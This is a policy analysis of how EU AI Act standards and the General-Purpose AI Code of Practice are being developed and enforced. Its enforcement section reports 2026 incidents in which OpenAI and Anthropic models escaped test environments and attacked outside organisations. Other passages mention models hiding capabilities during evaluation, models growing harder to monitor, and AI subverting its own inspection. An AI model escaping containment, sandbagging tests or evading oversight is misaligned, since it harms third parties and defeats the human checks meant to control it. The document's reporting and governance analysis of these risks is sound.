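JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025 and its extended deadline of August 2025, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. Commission officials told the committee that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. That is plausible, because few people know both machine learning and standards work, and fewer can spare several years for it. But the Commission also contributed to the delays. It issued the first request before the Act was final, and the amended request arrived only about two months before the new deadline.

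In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all their committees, adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry was positive, the standard could skip the formal vote.

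Within days, the leaders of several projects protested in a letter. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that they thought using handpicked experts violated the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. The law firm CMS noted in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that committee members also feared "serious unintended consequences". CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

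The reply is fair about the vote, since national bodies also vote during the enquiry and a standard would still need their approval. The treatment of comments is harder to defend. If a standard skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version. A consumer group could point out a real mistake and convince the whole committee, and the mistake would still be published. The Commission might notice it and refuse to cite the standard, but it might not. Companies could be relying on the uncorrected text until the next version.

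EN 18286 seems to have avoided this problem. According to its catalogue entry, a formal vote closed almost five months after the enquiry, which left time to revise the draft. The shortcut matters more for the drafts that were furthest behind.

### The postponed duties and the remaining drafts

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but no harmonised standard had been cited by then. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start to the availability of standards and other support. The EU legislators instead set fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which is dated 8 July 2026. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

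The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons for the change include the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures.

Fixed dates give companies certainty but remove the protection the Commission's proposal offered. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless the EU changes the law a second time. The regulation also requires the Commission to request further standards for AI in regulated products. These are supposed to build on the cited AI standards, so any delay to the first group could also delay the second.

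As of October 2026, everything except EN 18286 was still in development. For some drafts, the best indication of progress is the calendar that JTC 21 had in December 2025:

| Subject | Draft | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft for enquiry dated May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft for enquiry dated May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry planned from January 2026 |
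| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry planned from February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Framework standard | Enquiry planned by February 2026 |
| Datasets and bias | Two separate drafts | Working drafts expected by early 2026 |

EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity take as long, the Commission could cite them in the spring or early summer of 2027, about half a year before the first duties apply. Half a year is a short time for a company to change how it develops a product, and this estimate assumes that the Commission finds nothing seriously wrong with the drafts. The two drafts may well be harder to agree on than EN 18286, a standard for procedures and records, because they have to deal with what an AI system does.

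Most of the standards now seem unlikely to meet the boards' target of being ready by the end of 2026. The proposed new standardisation regulation would set clearer deadlines and allow interim documents to support conformity while a full standard is being prepared, but it is not yet law. Another delay would most affect companies that sell facial recognition systems. Without the standards or common specifications, these companies could not choose to assess themselves in December 2027 and would all need a notified body at the same time.

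## Why frontier models are governed by a code and not yet by a standard

The standards that JTC 21 is drafting will do little for the developers of the most capable models, because those standards support a different part of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) concerns "high-risk AI-systems", according to its full title. Its list of ten subjects mentions only "AI systems", but an annex ties the standards to Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, which cover the design of high-risk systems, their providers' quality management and conformity assessment. The duties of providers of general-purpose models are in Articles 53 and 55.

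Suppose a firm builds software for ranking job applicants on top of another company's language model. The firm provides a high-risk system, so it can use the new standards to measure the software's accuracy and keep the right records. The standards do not cover whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a bank. Following them would therefore not give the company that trained the model a presumption of conformity with its own duties.

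### Plans for a second request

The Act does provide for standards on general-purpose models. Under Article 40 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), the Commission must request standards for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", for the duties of general-purpose model providers. That phrase gives the Commission some freedom over whether and when to ask. The Commission must also request documents on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. None of the ten subjects in the 2025 request concerns energy, so it seems not to have made even that request yet.

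The Commission appears not to have requested standards for general-purpose models. According to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, it is delaying them to test the existing Code of Practice first. It has announced no date for them.

The standards committees also do not seem to have started work on a standard for frontier models without a request. JTC 21's accelerated programme covers what the Commission ordered in its 2023 request (M/593) and the 2025 amendment (M/613). Internationally, SC 42 has published standards on AI management and is working on testing methods, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers of general-purpose models could use some of this work, but none of it seems designed for the duties in Article 55.

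The Commission cannot simply write common specifications for these models either, because it would first have to request a standard.

There are good reasons to wait. Even EN 18286, a standard for procedures and records, took more than three years, and a standard for frontier models would have to lock in test methods that the developers themselves consider immature. But the delay leaves a gap in the law, because Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", and hardly any such protocols exist.

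### What a code can do under the AI Act

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to document their models, inform companies that build on them, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

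Articles 53(4) and 55(2) give a provider the same three ways to show that it complies:

- It can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published.
- It can follow a harmonised standard and gain the presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers.
- It can use "alternative adequate means", which the Commission then assesses.

Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, encourages and facilitates the drafting of a code. The Office and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, must ensure that the code covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Verfassungsblog (2025) calls the procedure co-regulatory because a public authority organises the work while others help write the text.

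A provider that follows a code can use it as evidence of compliance, but the European Commission does not have to presume that the provider complies. The Commission calls that presumption "unique to harmonised standards". In practice the difference may be fairly small. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the current Code is adequate for showing compliance. The Commission also enforces these duties, so it would struggle to argue that a company had followed the Code faithfully and still broken the law.

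In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that the Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made in a code when it sets a fine. Signing therefore makes supervision more predictable, but it also gives the AI Office a written list of promises to check.

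The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not these duties. While the amendment was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

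### How the Code was written

The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, most of them academics, served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it technically, and how a company should govern it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures.

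The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text and revised it after each round of comments. Dastra, a compliance software company, counts more than 1,000 participants, 1,600 written submissions and over 40 workshops. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, after three public drafts. It was more than two months past the Act's deadline, but only a little over nine months after the process began.

Model providers had more access than other participants. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists three channels for feedback: an online survey, working group meetings and "provider workshops". Companies that make general-purpose models could use all three, including the workshops with the chairs. A consumer group could fill in the survey and attend its working group, where it competed for attention with hundreds of other participants. The Act makes a similar distinction in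 Article 56, under which the AI Office may invite model providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process".

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, criticised the workshops for giving large technology companies privileged access. *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* (Bryson, 2025) reported a concern that the process was a "Trojan Horse" through which experts with present or past ties to the companies bypassed the EU's legitimate procedures.

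The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to providers, and it promised the other participants summaries. When the Code was finished, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Virkkunen was inviting companies to sign, but a critic of the workshops could have cited her words as evidence of the providers' influence over the Code.

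The justification is partly reasonable, because the chairs had to know whether a company could carry out a measure, and only a few companies could tell them. But a consumer group with only a summary could not answer a company's argument before the chairs decided. The chairs could have published the companies' main technical objections and invited replies.

The Code was more open than a European standard in one respect, because anyone could read three complete drafts while the text could still change, whereas JTC 21's working drafts are confidential until the public enquiry. The Code's weakness was the final decision, since no national body voted on the text and participants had no formal way to block it. Member states later had a say through the AI Board's assessment of whether the finished Code was adequate.

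### The Safety and Security chapter

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) divides the Code into two tiers, with basic requirements for all providers and stricter ones for models with systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter makes up the stricter tier, and its ten commitments roughly follow the order in which a developer would work, for example when preparing to release a model unusually good at finding software flaws.

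The developer begins with a framework that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risk. The framework has to specify when during development the developer will run quick tests, which levels of risk require action, and what safeguards apply at each level. It also has to estimate when the developer's models will reach the next level. Most of this will be familiar to the twelve companies that METR found had published such policies. A company can rewrite or drop its own policy whenever it likes, but a signatory has to give the AI Office its framework, review it at least once a year, and record what it changed and why.

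Next, the developer identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The first three largely match the areas the Forum's members already cover, while manipulation goes beyond them. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the mandatory list in the second draft but not in the third. It is hard to tell how much the companies influenced this change, but it brought the list closer to their existing practice.

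For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital computers. It gathers information from past incidents and research, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates, in numbers or words, how likely and how severe it would be. The methods resemble those in the Forum's reports, including a shortcut for models that are no more capable than an older one already shown to be safe. But the Code sets a minimum for elicitation, requiring testers to try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would and to guard against the model hiding what it can do during the test.

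The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later changes to the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not release the model until it has reduced the risk enough. The companies' capability thresholds work in much the same way, but the AI Office can question a signatory's reasons for choosing its tiers. The Code does not specify how much risk is too much, so two developers could set different tiers for the same capability and both defend them.

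The Code's safeguards also come largely from existing practice: filtering training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and releasing it in stages. The Code adds that they must withstand serious attempts to defeat them, for example by jailbreaking or retraining the model. To protect the model's weights, the developer must name the kinds of thief it is guarding against, including at least outside criminals and its own staff. A model is exempt from this security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model.

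The Code goes furthest beyond company practice on outside evaluation, which the Forum leaves to each developer's discretion. In addition to its own testing, the developer must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. After release, the developer must also give outside researchers free access to suitable versions of the model, including versions with few safeguards, and may not sue them for testing it in good faith.

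This is a considerable improvement on voluntary invitations, but the developer still chooses the evaluators. The exception for developers who cannot find a suitable evaluator could also become important, since few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous cyber abilities. If those organisations depend on a few developers for their income, they may hesitate to report unfavourable results.

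The developer sets out its results in a model report for the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. This resembles what Anthropic published for Claude 4. But the public may see only a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

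Reporting incidents also becomes a duty with deadlines. When a model is involved in an incident, the initial report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Further reports follow until the case is closed. The Forum's information-sharing agreement contains no such duty.

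### From a general commitment to a checklist

Commitment 8 covers who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires the company to define and allocate four responsibilities. For example, a board committee could be responsible for oversight, and the head of research could own the risk from that department's models. A chief risk officer could support and monitor the work, and internal auditors could provide assurance by checking whether the other arrangements function. Banks have long divided risk management similarly. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture.

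A company could meet the bare wording of Measure 8.1 by typing four job titles into its framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, explains what the measure should require in practice. It interprets the measure in three ways, which are standard in EU law:

- Literal interpretation starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, such as "oversight" or "assurance".
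- Systematic interpretation looks at the surrounding text and related law. For instance, Measure 1.1 requires the company to describe the allocation in its framework, so an informal understanding among managers is not enough.
- Teleological interpretation asks what the measure is for. If the head of research both owned a risk and provided the assurance, all four roles would exist on paper, but the assurance would be worthless.

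The analysis also considers two principles. The first is proportionality, that a requirement should not exceed what its purpose needs, which could justify a simpler arrangement in a small company. The second is *effet utile*, that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect, which counts against an arrangement that exists only on paper. The study then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the results to set priorities for all three measures and to draw up a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

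Three invented entries show what such a checklist makes possible:

The framework names the board committee that oversees systemic risk, and the committee's minutes show that it discussed the latest model before release. The person who monitors systemic risk does not report to the person who decides the release date. Internal auditors have had access to the original test results, including failed runs.

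An assessor could verify each item on the checklist in an afternoon. JTC 21 did similar work for Article 17 when it turned a general duty to have a quality management system into EN 18286. But that standard went through a public enquiry and a formal vote, while the checklist is an interpretation in a report and doesn't bind companies or courts. The AI Office can still base its next questions on the checklist, so companies would be unwise to ignore it.

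The method works well here because the commitment concerns an organisation. A checklist for acceptable risk would be much harder to write, because somebody would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies may also prepare for the checklist and neglect whatever it leaves out, so the assessment must still consider the purpose of the measure.

### IBM signed and Meta refused

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published the code's first 26 signatories (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). Five of the 21 companies on the Commission's current list belong to the Forum: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The other 16 are IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. No Chinese developer is on the list. xAI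 signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show that it meets the transparency and copyright rules in another way.

Meta is the only Forum member that has not signed the Code. When it refused in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. IBM, which founded the AI Alliance with Meta, signed the whole Code.

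The Safety and Security chapter had different implications for the two companies. IBM's Granite models are fairly small, and none is known to have crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations. As long as they stay below it, the chapter does not apply to IBM. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used about 4 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, so Meta would have had to comply with the whole chapter. It would also have had to show that its safeguards could withstand retraining, which is especially difficult for a model that anyone can download. IBM's signature is therefore weak evidence that the chapter suits developers of large open models. Mistral is a better example, because it also releases open models and has trained larger ones than IBM.

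Meta avoided the Code's specific commitments by refusing to sign, but its legal duties stayed the same. It must show that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information. Meta also has no place in the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up, with the AI Office as chair, to help apply the Code consistently. Meta may therefore be compared with the Code without having the signatories' opportunity to influence how the AI Office interprets unclear measures.

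This comparison is already happening to some extent. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU and saw the requests first-hand. The Code remains voluntary, but the AI Office apparently now uses it to assess companies that rejected it.

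### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, because its enforcement powers only began on 2 August 2026. It can now request technical documentation, evaluate models and demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The law firm Sorainen notes that the detailed procedural rules the Commission adopted on 20 July also cover access to models through programming interfaces. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the work, and Alessandro Abate of Oxford University is lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

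The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. In October Virkkunen said the main topics were security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. The Safety and Security chapter also covers all three.

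Two incidents in the summer made these questions urgent. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Regnier also mentioned the Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

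Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the questions: how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

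Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both companies have signed the Code and belong to the Forum. This did not prevent the incidents, but the AI Office can now compare what happened with what the companies had promised.

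It may find that comparison difficult. An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, also summarised by Uuk, complains that the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Staffing is probably the main constraint. According to Lawfare, a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

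The companies may also have a legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Constantin cites lawyers who say the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

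The Commission has a sensible argument about the purpose of the rules. A developer has to assess a dangerous model before releasing it, and an assessment that lets the model attack other organisations creates the harm it is meant to prevent. The Code supports this reading because signatories commit to managing risk throughout a model's life, including development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Commission's powers beyond the Act. If the exemption covers these tests, the AI Office could not fine a signatory for breaking its promises about them, and a harmonised standard would not change that.

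## How company knowledge could enter a European standard

A harmonised standard for frontier models would eventually take over from the Code, and whoever drafts it will need to know how developers test their models. Companies cannot send the Commission a text of their own for citation. Their knowledge has to go through a recognised body, and there are five ways of getting it there:

| Route | Who decides | Likely time | Result |
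|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff as experts in national committees | The working group, then the national bodies | Three years or more | European standard, harmonised if the Commission requested and cites it |
| Formal liaison with a technical committee | The same; the liaison organisation has no vote | The same | The same |
| CEN-CENELEC workshop agreement | The workshop's participants | 6 to 12 months of drafting | Reference document without a presumption of conformity |
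| ISO/IEC standard adopted in Europe | National bodies, first internationally and then in Europe | About three years, perhaps under one for a finished specification, plus the European adoption | European standard, with a presumption only if the Commission cites it |
| The Code developed into a standard | The Commission requests and cites; the national bodies adopt | Probably three years or more from the request | Harmonised standard |

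### The routes in practice

To help write a European standard, an engineer joins the committee of a national body, such as Germany's DIN, which can appoint the engineer to a working group of JTC 21. This is the most direct route, because the engineer can propose wording and defend it in person. Pouget and colleagues note that a code of conduct obliges experts to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even against the wishes of whoever pays their salary and travel. Members of the Forum and the Alliance very probably use this route, since campaigners complain that large technology companies are over-represented in JTC 21. But there is no official count. According to the European Commission, the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer.

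An association can also seek a formal liaison with a technical committee, which would let its representatives follow the drafts, attend meetings and comment, but not vote. A liaison would suit the Forum, which could speak for six companies at once. There appears to be no public record of a liaison between JTC 21 and either the Forum or the Alliance.

A workshop agreement is much quicker. A temporary group, open to anyone interested, writes a document and publishes it under the name of CEN or CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC (2024) confirms that people from outside Europe can take part, so an American company would not need a European subsidiary. Western Balkans Info Hub's *CEN-CENELEC Workshop Agreement (CWA)* gives a drafting time of about 6 to 12 months. CEN announces the plan at least 30 days before the first meeting, and any technical committee working on the same subject has 30 days to object. National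 bodies do not vote on the text. The agreement lasts three years, or up to six if renewed, and a technical committee can turn it into a European standard at any point.

The rules severely limit what a workshop could do for frontier AI. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and/or CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2024) rules out safety as a subject and says such agreements are not designed to support EU legislation. The previous edition, *CEN/CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2020), banned safety matters only in CENELEC. The 2024 edition still allows security as a subject if the workshop carries out a risk analysis, and its examples of security include cybersecurity and protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. But it counts "foreseeable misuse" as a safety matter. A workshop on protecting model weights from theft would probably be acceptable, while one on testing whether a model helps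 novices make a pathogen could count as either security or safety.

Neither the Forum nor the Alliance seems to have proposed a workshop. The Alliance's CUBE would be a good candidate once its interfaces stop changing, because it deals with compatibility and a workshop agreement may consist of computer code.

The international route starts in SC 42. An ordinary ISO/IEC standard takes about three years, but the two organisations' joint committee for information technology has a shorter procedure for publicly available specifications, which are finished documents from other organisations. An organisation must first be recognised as a submitter, which requires it to show how it reaches consensus and who may take part. The national bodies then vote on its text without redrafting it from scratch. The World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility guidelines became ISO/IEC 40500 through this procedure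 in 2012.

Pouget and colleagues write that the European organisations usually try to build on ISO/IEC work, partly because of trade rules. But European adoption brings no presumption of conformity by itself, and the Commission may find an international standard unsuitable, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. There appears to be no record of the Forum or the Alliance submitting a specification. The Forum came closest in 2025, when it asked NIST to send its draft on testing to SC 42. The Forum might struggle to gain recognition as a submitter itself, because it has six members and a capability condition for joining.

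The Code is the only European text that can be shown to draw on company knowledge. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, all the Western frontier developers took part in the drafting, and there were more than ten workshops with model providers. The speaker described the result as a kind of standard, "even though technically it's not a standard". To turn the Code into a formal standard, the Commission would have to request a standard for general-purpose models, and a committee would have to redraft the commitments as requirements that an assessor can check. The committee could use the Code as its first draft, but the national bodies would not have to keep what the companies and the chairs had agreed.

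### The argument for transfer

The case for bringing company knowledge into a standard rests on four premises:

1. A few companies hold the knowledge that a standard for frontier models needs.
2. They can write it down precisely enough for others to use.
3. They can disclose it without creating a danger or losing trade secrets.
4. The formal procedure will correct for their interests.

Only the developers see their unreleased models, the records of how people misuse the released ones, and what each safeguard costs to run. Knowledge of how to test models is more widespread. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that governments' AI safety institutes have technical experts and are particularly well placed to contribute to standards. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum credits METR with tests of autonomous AI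 research that differ from those developers typically use, and Apollo Research with methods for detecting models that secretly pursue their own aims. The Forum also concedes that developers may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects. A government laboratory, for example, may know more about nerve agents than an AI company does. A committee therefore needs facts from the companies, but other people could write much of the draft standard.

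Companies already publish a good deal about their tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025. If one checklist can be applied to the reports of three rival companies, at least the description of a test can be standardised.

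Testers' skill is harder to write into a standard. The Forum writes that when outsiders repeat a test, they often discover subtle problems, such as a model that reacts strongly to small changes in the prompt, or a biased scoring method. It also says that the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards, depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity. A standard can require a company to record every prompt and setting, but that wouldn't ensure that the testers are skilled or creative, so the standard would also need some requirement for their competence.

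The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed information about a safeguard could help people get around it, and that full replication may be impossible if it would expose a company's intellectual property. CEN and CENELEC offer limited protection for such information. Their working drafts are confidential, but a competitor's engineer may sit in the same working group, and the public enquiry later opens the draft to everyone. Under the copyright rules that the Commission described to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC also gain the right to exploit experts' contributions. The original owner may keep using the material only in ways that do not harm the joint work.

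Examination boards handle a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and marking rules but keeping the questions secret. A standard could describe the type of task, the scoring and the pass mark, while a trusted laboratory held the dangerous questions in confidence. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already lists "proxy evaluations" for classified material among its examples of testing methods. But a secret question bank is hard to reconcile with the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment, because a cited standard would depend on a test that companies had to pass but the public could not read. Secrecy is easy to defend for questions about pathogens, but the committee should usually find another method for trade secrets, since otherwise all companies would be legally measured against one company's product.

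**Whether procedure limits industry influence.** Mueller (2025), a law review article that favours AI standards, accepts that industry can capture them but argues that thoughtful institutional design and government support can manage the danger. The European procedure has useful safeguards, such as the public enquiry, the national votes and the Commission's assessment, but they work only if somebody outside the companies knows enough to object. If the companies' engineers tell a working group that a trial with 400 people in each group is not feasible, a consumer representative who has never run such a trial can't tell whether it is impossible or merely expensive.

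The search for consensus can also weaken a text. Pouget and colleagues point out that a working group may resolve a dispute by leaving out the controversial material. A pass mark would be an obvious thing to leave out. JTC 21's experts would have to resist this, and a large number of them are new to drafting standards, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for national officials. This is the weakest of the four premises. More rounds of comments would not strengthen it much, but paying independent testers to sit in the working groups probably would.

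### Company frameworks compared with risk-management standards

Even with honest companies and a fair committee, someone would have to fit the companies' frameworks into established risk management practice. ISO 31000, the general international standard on the subject, divides the work into setting criteria and then identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. Several studies have compared the frameworks with this scheme or similar ones.

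The October 2025 memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards* goes through it step by step. Its 23 authors, from universities, think tanks and standards groups, examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compared them with ISO 31000 and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894, and also drew on ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. The main differences were these:

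| Step | Risk-management standards | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Defining risk | Give a definition, such as the probability and severity of harm | Mostly leave it implicit |
| Setting criteria | Say how to measure likelihood and consequences | Describe scenarios in words, often without explaining the choice of threshold |
| Identifying risks | Search broadly for foreseeable risks | Mostly start from a fixed list of catastrophic risks |
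| Analysing risks | Combine several techniques and estimate the level of risk | Rely mainly on model tests, with no clear link from scores to likelihood or severity |
| Evaluating risks | Under Guide 51, judge the risk before and after safeguards | Only some do both, for example Microsoft's |

The aviation industry accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Most of the companies' thresholds cannot be compared with that figure, because they describe an ability or a scenario in words and give no probability of harm. For the same reason, nobody can say whether a company's top tier for biology represents as much risk as its top tier for AI research.

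The frameworks were ahead in other respects. Some include incident reporting and stress tests by outsiders, which the general risk standards mention rarely or not at all. Some use a quick test to decide whether a model needs a thorough one, and some give the model extra tools during testing because later users will do the same. The memo recommends combining these features with the standards' more systematic approach.

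A standard for frontier models could adopt one rule from ISO 14971 almost unchanged. Under this rule, a manufacturer may rely on the risk analysis of a similar older device only after systematically evaluating how the differences could lead to hazards. AI companies use the same shortcut when they compare a new model with an older one, but according to the memo, it is unclear whether they evaluate the differences this way.

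A second line of work grades the companies' frameworks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposed a complete scheme for AI developers based on established risk management, with measurable risk indicators and clearly defined thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) then scored the companies' documents against criteria derived from that scheme, in four equally weighted areas that include risk analysis and risk treatment. The study attributes the low scores to the field being young, whereas nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, developed both the scheme and the scoring, so a low score partly measures how far a company departs from SaferAI's own proposal, though the study publishes its reasons for each score so that companies can dispute them.

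MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* is harsher. MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, looked at five frameworks and concentrated on those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which it considered the stronger ones. It concluded that they fell below the baseline for risk assessment in mature fields. It added that an AI system, unlike a bridge or a reactor, might subvert its own inspection. That is a good reason to doubt whether methods from other industries, including those in ISO 31000, will be enough.

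The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar but milder conclusion. It calls the frameworks the companies' most detailed form of voluntary risk management, but finds that they typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds and do not fully align with international standards.

A standards committee can close only some of these gaps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of the ISO 31000 process and sorts the unsolved problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation of agreed practices. Committees are well suited to resolving the conflicts, such as those over what "risk" means, but they cannot create scientific consensus by voting. Where companies neglect an agreed practice, a requirement that an assessor checks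 may be enough. The paper notes, for example, that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems.

These studies agree on a lot, but they are not fully independent. Marta Ziosi is the first author of both the memo and the 2026 review, and people from SaferAI worked on both. The studies also assess only published documents, and a company may estimate likelihoods internally without publishing them. In that case, the gap is in disclosure, and a standard could close it fairly quickly.

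### Following one practice: third-party assessment

Both a Forum report and the Code cover third-party assessment, so comparing them shows how a practice changes as its wording becomes more binding. The Forum published its report on 4 August 2025, more than three weeks after the final Code appeared, and the Code's first draft already required independent testing, so the report did not inspire the Code. However, the companies behind the report had discussed the drafts with the Code's chairs.

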